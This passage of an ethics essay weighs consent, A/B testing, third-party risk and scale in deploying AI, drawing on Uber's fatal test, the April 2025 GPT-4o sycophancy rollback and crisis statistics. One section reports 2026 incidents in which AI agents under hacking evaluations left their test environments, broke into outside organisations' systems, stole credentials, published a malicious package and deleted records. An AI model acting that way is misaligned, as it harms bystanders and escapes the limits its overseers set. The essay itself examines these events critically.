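The scenarios closest to AI are about the design of self-driving cars, and their results conflict. In Meyer and colleagues' study, 28% of participants objected to the test, while 12% and 19% objected to the two policies. Heck and colleagues' participants preferred the test to their least-liked policy. In Chlond and colleagues' survey, 21% thought the test morally best and 57% favoured one policy. Scenarios about cars are a poor guide to how people would react to a test on a chatbot they confide in.

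If many people lose confidence in a company when they learn that it experimented on them, preserving public trust is a reason for the company to ask first. But to judge whether their objection is sound, we have to examine the argument for it rather than rely on surveys.

### Two ways to be consistent

The A/B illusion consists of three beliefs that can't all be true:

- A company may impose either of two versions on everyone without asking.
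- Choosing between them at random for each person is no worse than imposing one on everyone.
- A company may not choose at random without asking.

Meyer's argument shows that we must give up at least one of these, but not which. Someone who gives up the ban on random choice concludes that experiments need less consent than people think. Someone who keeps the ban can give up the company's freedom to impose an untested version, and conclude that releases need more justification than they usually get.

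Meyer's work supports both conclusions. She wants the public to applaud low-risk tests, and in a 2019 talk she said that organisations able to randomise "often have an ethical obligation to experiment". But she also writes that powerful people sometimes shouldn't make untested choices for everyone. If a new product is likely enough to cause serious harm, she favours trials in small groups before general release, as with drugs. She adds that A/B tests of digital products are usually quick and cheap, so makers have less excuse for releasing those products untested.

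*Strengthening research preparedness for crises*, a study of Norwegian government agencies, reports that officials found it easier to introduce a programme on a large scale, even when its effects were uncertain, than to phase it in so that researchers could study it. A law that required consent for A/B tests but nothing for releases would push AI companies in the same direction, because the easiest way to comply would be to stop testing and release the new version to everyone.

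### When one version may be harmful

Suppose a company has made its companion chatbot more affectionate. It expects to sell more subscriptions with the new version, but some staff suspect that the change will lead lonely users to withdraw from their friends. The company proposes to give the new version to half its users and compare the two groups.

Meyer's argument doesn't justify this test, because it applies only to a choice between two policies that would each be acceptable for everyone. If it would be wrong for the company to give the affectionate version to all its users, choosing half of them at random doesn't make it acceptable to give it to that half.

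Testing the version on some people is better than releasing it to everyone, as the company might argue, but the company could also withhold it. Meyer similarly argues that if Facebook wanted to tilt its News Feed towards one election candidate, the right response would be to stop it rather than measure how well the tilt worked.

If the affectionate version might also do a lot of good, the company could try it on adults who know about the suspected harm and agree to take part. If it harms one user in a thousand, releasing it to ten million people would harm 10,000, testing it on half of them would harm 5,000, and a trial with 10,000 volunteers would harm about ten.

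The case changes if the suspect version is the one everybody already uses. Meyer sees the Facebook study this way. Earlier studies had produced conflicting evidence about whether friends' cheerful posts or their gloomy ones made users feel worse. In her view, a company that ignored such evidence would be exploiting its users. If the company tests a replacement on half of them, nobody is worse off than before unless the replacement is worse. Insisting on everyone's consent could leave all of them with a harmful product for longer. This argument holds only while there is real doubt about which version is better. Once the company has good evidence, it should switch everyone to the better version rather than keep half of them on the worse one to get a more precise figure.

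### When neither version seems harmful

Suppose a company wants to know whether its chatbot should list its sources at the end of an answer or beside each claim. It could reasonably give everyone either version. If it told users about the test, they might check the sources more carefully than usual, which would spoil the result. Here Meyer's argument for less consent is convincing. Anyone who demanded consent for this test would also have to demand it for every layout change, which nobody does.

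Companies can still be open about testing in general. Meyer praises Riot Games, which uses experiments to learn how to reduce harassment in its online game League of Legends. The company is unusually frank about its A/B tests, although as far as she knows it doesn't seek anything like informed consent to each one.

It is hard to know that neither version is harmful, because people may suspect no problem only because nobody has looked for one. *Beyond ATE* (2025), a paper on the design of A/B tests, treats AI systems as "black boxes" whose performance people often can't predict by reasoning about how they work. A new feature may help experienced users but confuse newcomers. This unpredictability is a strong reason to test, but it is equally a reason to doubt a company that says both of its versions are obviously safe. There is less reason for doubt when the change is familiar, such as where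 sources are placed. If a chatbot has a new kind of memory or personality, I would treat a lack of complaints as only weak evidence that it is safe.

### Does randomising treat people as material?

One can also escape the contradiction by arguing that choosing at random can be worse than imposing one version. When the chief executive picks one letter for everyone, she picks the one she thinks will serve them best, but when she tosses a coin, the letter an employee gets depends on her need for a comparison rather than on his interests. Even if he gets the same letter either way, the coin toss makes him a source of data. O'Neil raises the possibility that people have a separate right not to be experimented on. If they do, the chief executive infringes it even if the letter benefits the employee.

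Meyer accepts that the men in Tuskegee were a mere means to other people's ends. They bore the risk, and neither they nor people like them were likely to benefit from the results. The employees in her example differ because the company will use what it learns to write them a better letter. An executive who follows a hunch isn't considering each employee's interests either. Her answer is a good one as long as the company acts on the result. Meyer says a company that runs an important test without consent and then changes nothing may have a duty to publish what it found, so that users can decide for themselves.

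Her answer works less well when the company learns something it can use against its customers. In 2000, Amazon randomly varied the price of DVDs to see how demand would respond, and *Beyond ATE* recounts the severe backlash when customers found out. Charging people different prices for the same disc was unfair in a way that charging everyone either price would not have been, so randomly assigning people to one of two acceptable policies isn't always acceptable. The customers were also supplying information that could help Amazon charge them more. An AI company would be doing much the same if it tested how much flattery makes users willing to pay for a subscription.

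But unequal treatment probably doesn't explain all of the objection to experiments. In one of Meyer and colleagues' scenarios, patients at a walk-in clinic already receive one of two blood pressure drugs depending on which doctor is free. People still rated a formal experiment lower, although the gap was about 30% smaller than in the version without the walk-in clinic. In a second sample it was barely detectable.

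A company can avoid treating people as material by asking for their help. Rethinking Clinical Trials' summary of one of Meyer's talks suggests telling patients that nobody knows whether A or B is better and asking if they would help find out. If asking first would ruin the test, the company can at least explain it afterwards. Meyer reports that many managers resist even this because they fear outraging their staff, and that an ethics board may then refuse to approve the experiment. The manager usually ends up acting on her hunch and sending everyone the same letter.

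## Working out who bears the risk

The chief executive in Meyer's example has a list of everyone who will get a letter. A doctor running a trial also has a list of participants, and can explain the risks to each person and phone them all if the drug turns out to be dangerous. Many AI deployments have no such list. A company knows who has opened an account, but an account holder may use the system on somebody else, and the system may affect people whom neither of them has met.

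### Four groups of people

The people who choose to use a system are the easiest to find. They can usually read about it first and choose another if they don't like it.

Other people are affected by a system that an employer, a hospital or a public agency uses. Amazon, for example, tested a robot called Digit in its American warehouses to find out whether it could work safely alongside people. The warehouse workers didn't choose the robot, and a patient may not know that her hospital uses software to read her scans.

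Third parties are people who neither use a system nor agreed to its use. A pedestrian near a self-driving car is a third party, but third parties can also be far from the technology. If a man asks a chatbot about his sister's illness, the company then holds information about her that she never gave it. Medical research has third parties too, such as the friends and relatives whom the men in Tuskegee might have infected, but in most trials the people who enrol bear most of the risk.

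If the feared harm is catastrophic, everyone is exposed. Mollen's example is geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to offset global warming. In 2011 British scientists planned to pump a few dozen litres of water up a hose to a balloon a kilometre high, but they called the test off after a public controversy. The test itself could hardly have hurt anybody, but people could not opt out of a large-scale change to the climate. Miller warns that AI could threaten humanity's survival, a risk that would also fall on everyone.

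| Group | Example | Can the organisation name them beforehand? | What would refusing cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Someone who signs up for a chatbot | Yes, if they need an account | The use of the product |
| People on whom an organisation uses a system | A warehouse worker beside a test robot | Usually | Perhaps a job, a treatment or a benefit |
| Third parties | A pedestrian near a self-driving car | Rarely | Staying away, if they know about the system at all |
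| Everyone | People living under an altered climate | There is no one to leave off the list | They can't refuse |

The warehouse worker and the pedestrian need different protection. Amazon could easily ask each worker for consent, but a worker who fears for her job may not feel free to refuse. The pedestrian doesn't face that pressure, but nobody knows in advance that he is the person whose consent is needed.

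### When nobody knows whom to ask

Mollen calls the pedestrian's difficulty the "identification problem". Researchers have some duties to the people their work affects that they can't carry out without knowing who those people are, and in many tests outside the laboratory they can't know. They then either leave those duties undone or need a good reason why the duties don't apply.

Sometimes it is unclear who counts as bearing the risk. Scientists who plan field trials of gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, generally agree that they should involve the local community but disagree about where that community ends. In other cases everyone agrees who counts, but the tester can't identify those people beforehand. To get consent from everyone at risk, a company that tests a car on public roads would have to know in advance who was going to cross those roads.

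Earlier writers saw the difficulty of identifying who bears the risk mainly as an obstacle to consent. Martin and Schinzinger, who described engineering as a social experiment, also wrote about a "consenter identification problem". Mollen argues that the difficulty also affects most of the other protections in research ethics. A tester who doesn't know who the people are can't debrief them or let them withdraw. The tester also can't exclude especially vulnerable people, because anyone nearby becomes part of the test.

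Compensation also fails when the people harmed can't be identified. France tested nuclear weapons in the Algerian Sahara around 1960 and in 2010 acknowledged responsibility for the consequences. By then many of the people affected had died or were hard to trace. Nomads had also collected contaminated scrap metal from the test sites and melted it down for jewellery and kitchen utensils, which exposed people well beyond the desert.

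The seriousness of the problem depends on how much control the tester has over the setting. Facebook knew exactly which accounts' News Feeds it had altered. Dutch police who gave 100 officers body cameras could not have listed the people those officers would film. Mollen thinks failing to identify people is worse when the tester has the means to do so. A chatbot company does not know which third parties its product will affect, but it can message every account holder, so it has no excuse for failing to ask its users for consent.

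A tester can also change the setting, for example by closing a street or moving the test into a warehouse with a guarded door, but this makes the test less realistic and may defeat its purpose. The political scientists Rose McDermott and Peter Hatemi, whom Mollen quotes, have less sympathy with researchers who say consent is too difficult to get: "If one can manipulate millions, then one can consent millions." They point out that governments already use billboards, radio and phone alerts to warn people about fires and closed roads. This is a good answer to the claim that nobody could have told the public. But a billboard that gives notice doesn't record whether anyone agreed, and it may leave people who object with nothing they can reasonably do.

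### Being in a test or staying away

Mollen and Klenk's idea of "coupling" explains what such people lose. One of the tests in Stratumseind, the nightlife street in Eindhoven, used coloured lighting to try to make people less aggressive, and it ran for two years. People could still go out and be tested, or stay at home, but they could no longer go out without being part of an experiment, which is presumably what most visitors had been choosing to do.

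Telling people about the test lets them weigh the two remaining choices, but neither telling them nor getting their consent restores the missing one. Mollen and Klenk therefore think that coupling raises a moral question even when people agree to it, as the residents of experimental houses do when they sign up to live there. Mollen and Klenk consider what people must give up, how objectionable the test is, and how much control people have. To judge control, they ask whether anyone informed or consulted the people affected and whether those people can get the two options separated again.

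An obvious objection is that coupled options are common in ordinary life. For example, nobody can drive on a toll road without paying the toll. Mollen and Klenk answer that drivers know about the toll, and that if the road was built as a toll road, nobody ever had the option of using it free. Introducing a toll on a free road does take an option away, and they accept that this raises questions like those about experiments.

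The toll-road reasoning has an awkward consequence for digital products that, as Taylor describes, stay in "continual beta", with the company testing them on users from the first day. These users never had a version without tests, so they have lost nothing. A company that experiments on people from the start would therefore be easier to defend than one that begins later, which can't be right if the tests are the same. It makes more sense to ask whether people have a decent alternative now than whether they had one before.

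Organisations can often offer people an alternative. A chatbot company can let users stay on a stable version. A hospital can offer to have a doctor read the scan without the software, and Koko could have let people ask for replies written by a volunteer without AI. These options don't help third parties, who have no way to choose them.

### Self-driving cars on public roads

In March 2018, one of Uber's experimental self-driving cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a four-lane road near Tempe, Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise that it was about to hit her, and the test driver Uber had put in the car to monitor it was looking at a smartphone. According to Mollen, Uber had lower standards for its test drivers than other companies did, and neither Uber nor the state had told the public about the tests. Uber suspended its tests in Arizona after the crash.

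The person in the car was an employee whom Uber could brief and supervise. Herzberg was a third party, and to get her consent, Uber would have had to ask everybody who might cross any road its cars used. She couldn't avoid the test by choosing a different product, and she couldn't avoid the roads because nobody had announced the test.

The risk Uber imposed on pedestrians in Tempe differed from the risk of ordinary traffic, even though pedestrians don't consent to ordinary traffic either, as Wertheimer's comparison with drivers suggests. Ordinary drivers have passed a test, and pedestrians have a lifetime's experience of how they behave. Many pedestrians also drive, so they impose on others the same kind of risk they accept. Uber put a self-driving car of uncertain ability on the road, and Uber alone decided how carefully to monitor it.

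A consent procedure probably wouldn't have saved Herzberg, but an attentive monitor or better software might have. So for third parties, the concern about protection from harm leads mainly to safety standards that don't depend on anyone's agreement. The concern about authority over one's own life is harder to satisfy, since even a well-run test would have exposed her to a risk she had no say in.

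Self-driving cars have since become a commercial service. Alphabet reported in April 2025 that its subsidiary Waymo was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Passengers knowingly order a self-driving car, but pedestrians are exposed to its risks without being asked, much as Herzberg was. If the cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, pedestrians are better off with them, and the lack of consent becomes much less troubling. But a company can't claim this until it has the evidence, and some pedestrians bear the risk while the company collects it.

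### Outsiders whose systems AI agents entered in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had broken into the computer systems of outside organisations. The companies had been testing how good their models were at hacking, and the systems' owners had no part in the tests.

The best-known of them is Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. It discovered the break-in itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials that its services used. The company rebuilt the compromised machines, called in forensic specialists, informed the police and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked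 its requests, so it ran an openly available model on its own computers.

Hugging Face still didn't know whose model had attacked it. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the intrusion the agents ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into a system belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user's account on another, unnamed service. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services, and said that the agents had used one to relay traffic and another to store data. It said it would notify the owners of the services, who may not be the people whose accounts the agents entered.

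OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what its models did to three organisations in incidents going back to April. At one company, a model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another model scanned about 9,000 possible targets, then broke into a company's web application. A third published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company. The model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems.

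Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and notified the three organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had reached only two of them, and neither had noticed anything. In a new summary in September, Anthropic reported that it had now notified all affected parties, and that the model at the first company had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The July account did not mention the deletion.

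The September report added a fourth incident, from January. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* that a model gained control of an outside system and read the personal information of one person connected with its owner. Anthropic found this case only in August, so at least six months passed before anyone could have told that person. Muncaster also reports that outside researchers, the Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki that OpenAI's agents had turned into a message board. OpenAI confirmed this.

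These outsiders were not research subjects in the usual sense, since the companies were studying their models. Mollen cites a better term, "research bystanders", for people whom a study affects unintentionally. Nobody could have listed them on a consent form, because the model that published the package wasn't targeting a particular company, and the package ran wherever a machine installed it. It still isn't obvious who should count as affected. Anthropic counted the security company, but the package also ran on 14 other systems, and the database at the first company held other people's data.

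The companies can say that such tests protect the public, because a developer has to know what a model can do before it can build safeguards. That is a strong reason to run the tests, but not to expose outsiders. A road test has to happen on a road with other people on it, whereas these tests were supposed to run in isolation. Anthropic believes that its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Outsiders therefore bore a risk that the companies didn't need to impose to learn what they wanted to know.

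Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published. At least one affected company therefore seems to bear no grudge, but that doesn't mean it had agreed to the break-in. Officials may take a stricter view, since EU investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open as early as December (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

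### If everyone had a veto

Even if Uber had been able to ask everyone in Tempe, requiring their consent would have given each of them a veto. This is Hansson's main objection to consent in such cases, in *Informed Consent Out of Context* (2006). A veto does no damage in a medical trial, because someone who refuses stays out and the trial continues with the others. But a car can't share a road with only the residents who have agreed to it. One refusal would have ended the test for everybody, including those who wanted it, and a single resident could have demanded money in return for agreeing. Requiring everyone's consent would also stop bridges, factories and most traffic.

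The objection is much weaker for users and for people on whom an organisation uses a system. A chatbot company can leave people who refuse out of an A/B test, and a hospital can usually care for one patient without the software. In both cases a refusal affects only the person who refuses, as it does in a trial. A company can't ask every pedestrian for consent, but that doesn't justify failing to ask its customers.

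For third parties we need another test of when a risk is acceptable. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff set out the difficulty in their 2012 survey, *The Moral Problem of Risk Impositions*. A right not to be exposed to any risk would forbid almost everything, which they call the "problem of paralysis". Accepting every risk whose total benefits exceed its total harms could let a few people suffer badly so that many others gain a little. Some philosophers look for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, but Hayenhjelm and Wolff find it unclear how to formulate these, especially for new risks that affect huge numbers of people, such as climate change.

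Mollen summarises Hansson's distinction between two ways of weighing risks. One compares the total risk to everybody with the total benefit, so it would allow the tests in Tempe if enough future passengers gained, even if a few pedestrians were harmed. The other requires each person's risk to be outweighed by benefits to that same person, so Herzberg herself would have had to benefit. Mollen objects that a tester can't do either calculation without knowing who is exposed. This seems too strict, because Uber didn't need Herzberg's name to estimate the danger to a typical pedestrian crossing a road at night, just as an insurer doesn't need to know which of its customers will crash.

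Hansson's own proposal, in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), starts from a right not to be exposed to risk, but lets others expose a person to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Ordinary traffic roughly qualifies, because you and I endanger each other by driving past each other's houses, and we both get to travel. Carefully supervised tests of self-driving cars might qualify too, if the cars are likely to make the streets safer and someone compensates the injured. The tests that killed Herzberg did not qualify, because Uber saved effort by watching its cars less closely than its rivals did, and pedestrians got nothing in return for the extra danger.

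The 2026 break-ins fail the same test more clearly. The wiki's owners got no right to use OpenAI's servers in exchange for the use of their own. Hansson's condition is useful only if we also ask whether people could have had the same benefit with less risk, and in the 2026 cases they could. Without that question, an AI company could argue that its technology will eventually benefit everybody, so every risk on the way belongs to a system that works to everyone's advantage. The condition would then permit almost anything.

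In *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022), Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can be wrong even if no harm follows, when it subjects the person who bears the risk to the arbitrary power of the person who imposes it. This explains why one might object to the tests in Tempe even on days when nobody was hurt. It also applies to a decision at OpenAI. According to Axios, an alert on 27 June flagged suspicious activity by the agents, and staff on duty decided that the test did not have to stop. The decision may have looked reasonable at the time, but nobody outside OpenAI whom it put at risk knew about it or could challenge it.

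If the wrong lies in unchecked power, the remedy is to check that power, which doesn't require giving each person a veto. An outside body could have the authority to stop a test, or people could give collective approval through representatives. But the theory has no standard for how much risk is too much. A community with full control over testing could still approve a dangerous test, and a minority might suffer for it. So we need to ask Hansson's question about fair advantage as well as Maheshwari and Nyholm's question about power.

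Catastrophic risk is the hardest case for all of these approaches. Giving everyone on earth a veto would stop any project, but without one a few companies may decide for everyone. Hansson's condition that the system work to each person's advantage is also hard to meet, because compensation can make up for many smaller risks but can't help people who are dead.

### Who gains and who pays

Deploying an AI system can divide burdens and benefits as unfairly as the studies that led to the Belmont Report's principle of justice, even if nobody intends it. If a hospital uses software to read scans faster, patients may get earlier diagnoses and the hospital may save money, so the people at risk at least share in the benefit. If an employer uses software to monitor its workers, the employer may get nearly all the benefit, while workers the software wrongly flags may lose their jobs.

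The benefits may also arrive too late to help the people who bore the risk. Future pedestrians may be safer because of what companies learned on public roads, but that did not help Herzberg. Some medical trials also mainly help later patients, and researchers justify them partly by the participants' consent. Without consent, the justification depends more on keeping the risk low and compensating people who are harmed.

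In the 2026 incidents, the companies learned a great deal about their models, while outsiders had to deal with part of the harm. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and its users had to check their own accounts. OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to a programme that provides its cyber-capable models to defenders. This gave Hugging Face something in return, but such help is most useful to a company with a security team that can use it, which the operators of a small wiki are less likely to have.

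Protection for bystanders is also uneven because, as Mollen points out, the safeguards depend on who runs the test. A pedestrian faces the same risk from a university's experimental car as from a company's, and usually can't tell whose car it is.

An organisation that expects to gain from a deployment can reduce this unfairness by agreeing beforehand to pay for harm to third parties and by giving them a way to report it. Anthropic had to search for the organisations its models had entered, and was still trying to reach one when it published its first account.

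## Weighing scale and reversibility

Suppose a new version of a chatbot seriously harms one user in 100,000. A sensible person might accept that risk without much thought. But OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. If they all got this version, it would seriously harm about 12,000 of them.

Benefits multiply in the same way. If the version also protected three users in 100,000 from serious harm, it would help 36,000 people, and the good would outweigh the harm by the same ratio whether it had a million users or a billion. So a large number of people harmed doesn't by itself make a release wrong. But with more users, a mistake can harm more people, and preventing it costs less per user. A company that gives everyone a faulty version may harm thousands of people before it learns anything, while a million-dollar safety study costs less than a tenth of a cent per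 user.

### What a test on 10,000 people can rule out

Suppose the company first tries the version on 10,000 people and sees no case of the harm. The harm could still affect about 3 in every 10,000 people. If each person has a probability p of suffering it, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for p.

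For a test of 10,000 people, the limit is 3 in 10,000, which would be 360,000 of OpenAI's 1.2 billion users. The true number may be zero, but the test can't exclude one that high.

A harm that affects one person in 100,000 is far below this limit. A test on 10,000 people would find no cases about nine times out of ten, and the company would need to test about 300,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

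| People who get the new version | Expected cases at a true rate of 1 in 100,000 | Highest rate still plausible if no case appears |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 3 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 3 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 million (1% of users) | 120 | 1 in 4 million |
| 1.2 billion (all users) | 12,000 | 1 in 400 million |

If the company released the version to 1% of its users, noticed the 120 cases and stopped, it would spare almost 11,900 other people. This is a strong argument for the gradual release that AI companies favour.

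The arithmetic holds only if the test users resemble later users, the test lasts long enough for the harm to develop, and someone recognises the harm when it occurs. A week's test on 10,000 healthy adults provides little evidence about the risk to a teenager who talks to the chatbot every night for a year.

### Risk to one person and harm to everyone

These numbers matter more for some reasons for requiring consent than for others. A person's authority over her own body and life doesn't depend on how many other people are in the test. A company that secretly uses her as material wrongs her even if she is the only one. How much consent protects her from harm depends on her own risk, and at 1 in 100,000 a warning gives her little reason to refuse. Public trust depends more on the total, because 12,000 injuries are much more likely than one to become widely known.

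Consent also does little to reduce the total harm unless many people refuse. If all 1.2 billion users read about the risk and accept it, the version still harms about 12,000 of them. Reducing the total therefore requires other tools, such as a limit on how many people get the version before the first results are in. The usual research categories don't do much to limit the total. Review boards can be less strict about a study with "minimal risk", meaning risk no greater than that of daily life or routine examinations, but they assess that risk for each subject, so a study of 12 million people can qualify as easily as a study of twelve.

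Some people can also face a large risk even when the average is small. A rate of 1 in 100,000 might mean that 1% of users face a risk of 1 in 1,000 and the rest face none. A warning and a real chance to refuse would be valuable to that 1%, provided they knew they were in that group.

Van de Poel distinguishes individual risks, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective ones, such as an explosion at a chemical plant. Most of a chatbot's risks to its users are individual. But everyone gets the same version at about the same time, so one error by the company can harm many people at once, as an industrial accident does.

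### How drug trials limit exposure

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials before it goes on sale. In phase 1, researchers give it to a few dozen volunteers to find a safe dose. Phase 2 tests it on up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers expose more people to the drug only as they learn more about it, and monitoring continues after it reaches the market.

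Drug trials also miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, the true rate could still be 1 in 1,000. An AI company can recruit far more people than that, so it could detect rare harms better than a drug company can. But its early stages are also much larger. In the example above, the release to 1% of users would harm more people than a typical phase 1 trial enrols.

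Large trials often have stopping rules too. Before the trial starts, the researchers write down which results would end it early. An independent committee examines the data at set times and can recommend stopping if the drug is doing harm, if it is already clearly better, or if the trial has no realistic chance of showing a benefit. The thresholds are strict because a committee that looks often enough will eventually see an alarming difference that is due to chance. Setting them beforehand makes it harder for people who have worked on the drug for years to explain away bad results.

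The Nuremberg Code required the scientist in charge to stop a dangerous experiment. Van de Poel adapts this duty in his conditions for gradual introduction, arguing that whoever introduces a technology should be able and willing to change or stop it. He also wants society to avoid "lock-in", where people depend on one technology so heavily that they can no longer switch to another.

Under a stopping rule for a chatbot, the company might commit to withdrawing a new version if its users show signs of crisis more often than users of the old one, by a margin fixed in advance. Someone outside the team that wants to launch the version should check the figures. Such a rule covers only harms that someone has thought of. Van de Poel notes that medical researchers usually know which effects are possible, even if they don't know how likely they are, whereas some effects of a new technology are entirely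 unknown.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, in April 2025, it had a staged process of this general kind but no published stopping rule. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong in unusual detail.

OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write answers, scoring the answers on several measures, and adjusting the models to produce more answers like those that score well. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes meant to improve the model's memory and give it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main measure that had kept the model from flattering people. Users tend to reward agreement, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

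Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts talk to the model, checked its safety, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the model. Some of the experts said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing flattery in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the experts to look for it, and none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the experts' unease against the users' approval, and it launched the update.

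The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users widely reported that it supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had that version back overnight and paying users were due to get it later on Tuesday 29 April.

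The episode lasted about five days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update was available to a very large number of people. Neither of the company's two accounts includes an estimate of how many of them were harmed.

A larger A/B test would not have prevented this. The test measured ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product, and the flattering model did well on those measures. Ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. The rule of three is likewise useful only if the company counts the relevant harm.

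OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call". It had not announced the update beforehand because it expected people to notice little difference. It promised to explain even small updates in future, and said that concerns about a model's personality could now block a launch even when the figures look good. It also said it would sometimes let users opt in to an early test phase. This comes closest to asking for consent, though OpenAI said it was meant to get better feedback.

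### What the crisis figures show

Six months later the company published its first estimates of how many people show signs of crisis while using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of the people active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent and that 0.15% show signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though the groups overlap.

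If the same shares held among 1.2 billion users, about 840,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.8 million would be in each of the other two groups. But the shares may have changed. OpenAI gave no new ones in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) in February or in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) in May. In November 2026 *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for emotional support, still relied on the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning.

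Some of the people counted are not in crisis. OpenAI compares its detection system to a medical test for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 is ill and the test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, it will flag about ten healthy people for every sick one. The company accepts some false alarms because a stricter system would miss more people who are at risk.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused these crises. According to CDC's *About Suicide Prevention*, 14.3 million American adults seriously thought about suicide in 2024, 4.6 million planned an attempt and 2.2 million made one. Many people use ChatGPT, so some of those in crisis will tell it how they feel. They may have turned to it because they were already desperate, and it may have helped some of them. The total could be the same whether ChatGPT comforts nearly everyone or makes thousands of people worse.

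To find out which is true, researchers would have to compare similar people who differ only in the chatbot they use, as a randomised test does. Even a randomised test may miss a small effect. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week whichever version they have, and a new version adds one user in 100,000. With 12 million people on each version, about 18,000 users of the old version and 18,120 users of the new one would show these signs. Two groups of 12 million on the same version would differ by more than 120 about half the time by chance. Yet across all 1.2 billion users, the new version would cause 12,000 more people to show these signs every week.

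Other evidence comes from individual cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 survey reports of mental health harms linked to chatbot use, only some of which involved delusions. Eleven mentioned suicidal thoughts and four mentioned a death by suicide. Reports like these show what can happen to a person, but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many users had no such experience. In February 2026 OpenAI said that a court in California had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one proceeding. Any findings about the people in those cases won't show how often such harms occur either.

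For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 with "AI psychosis", defined as psychotic symptoms made worse by using a chatbot. Clinicians recorded 24 of these cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The timing fits the suspicion that a flattering model like GPT-4o is dangerous, but many more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to ask about them. The researchers say their design can't establish causation.

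They also say that their rate, 0.013% of patients, agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the figures don't seem comparable. Their rate is the share of a hospital's patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's estimates are for the share of a product's users in a single week. The hospital's rate is probably also too low, because it includes only patients whose chatbot use a clinician recorded.

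The study is more informative about who is at risk. In 18 of the 28 cases, the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in only three did it seem to have set off new ones in a healthy person. But 17 of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so a warning addressed to "people with psychosis" would have seemed irrelevant to most of the patients before they fell ill. A broader warning might have reached more of them, since 24 of the 28 had previously received outpatient treatment.

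The Vanderbilt researchers needed an ethics review board's approval, with a waiver of consent, just to read existing notes. OpenAI needed neither for its update, and Miller complained about this contrast.

### Which harms can be undone

Van de Poel's last condition is that harm should be reversible or, if that is impossible, that the people harmed should be compensated. Developers may be able to withdraw an AI system but not repair the harm it has already done.

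| What has happened | Can the company stop it? | Can anyone repair the effects? |
|---|---|---|
| A bad model update | Yes, within about a day | Only in part, if people have already acted on its answers |
| A wrong decision about someone, such as refusing a loan | Yes, once someone notices | Often, by correcting the decision and paying for the loss |
| Emotional dependence | Not simply by withdrawing the product | Sometimes, over a long time |
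| A death | Only by protecting other users | No |
| Publication of a model's weights | No | That depends on what people do with the copies |

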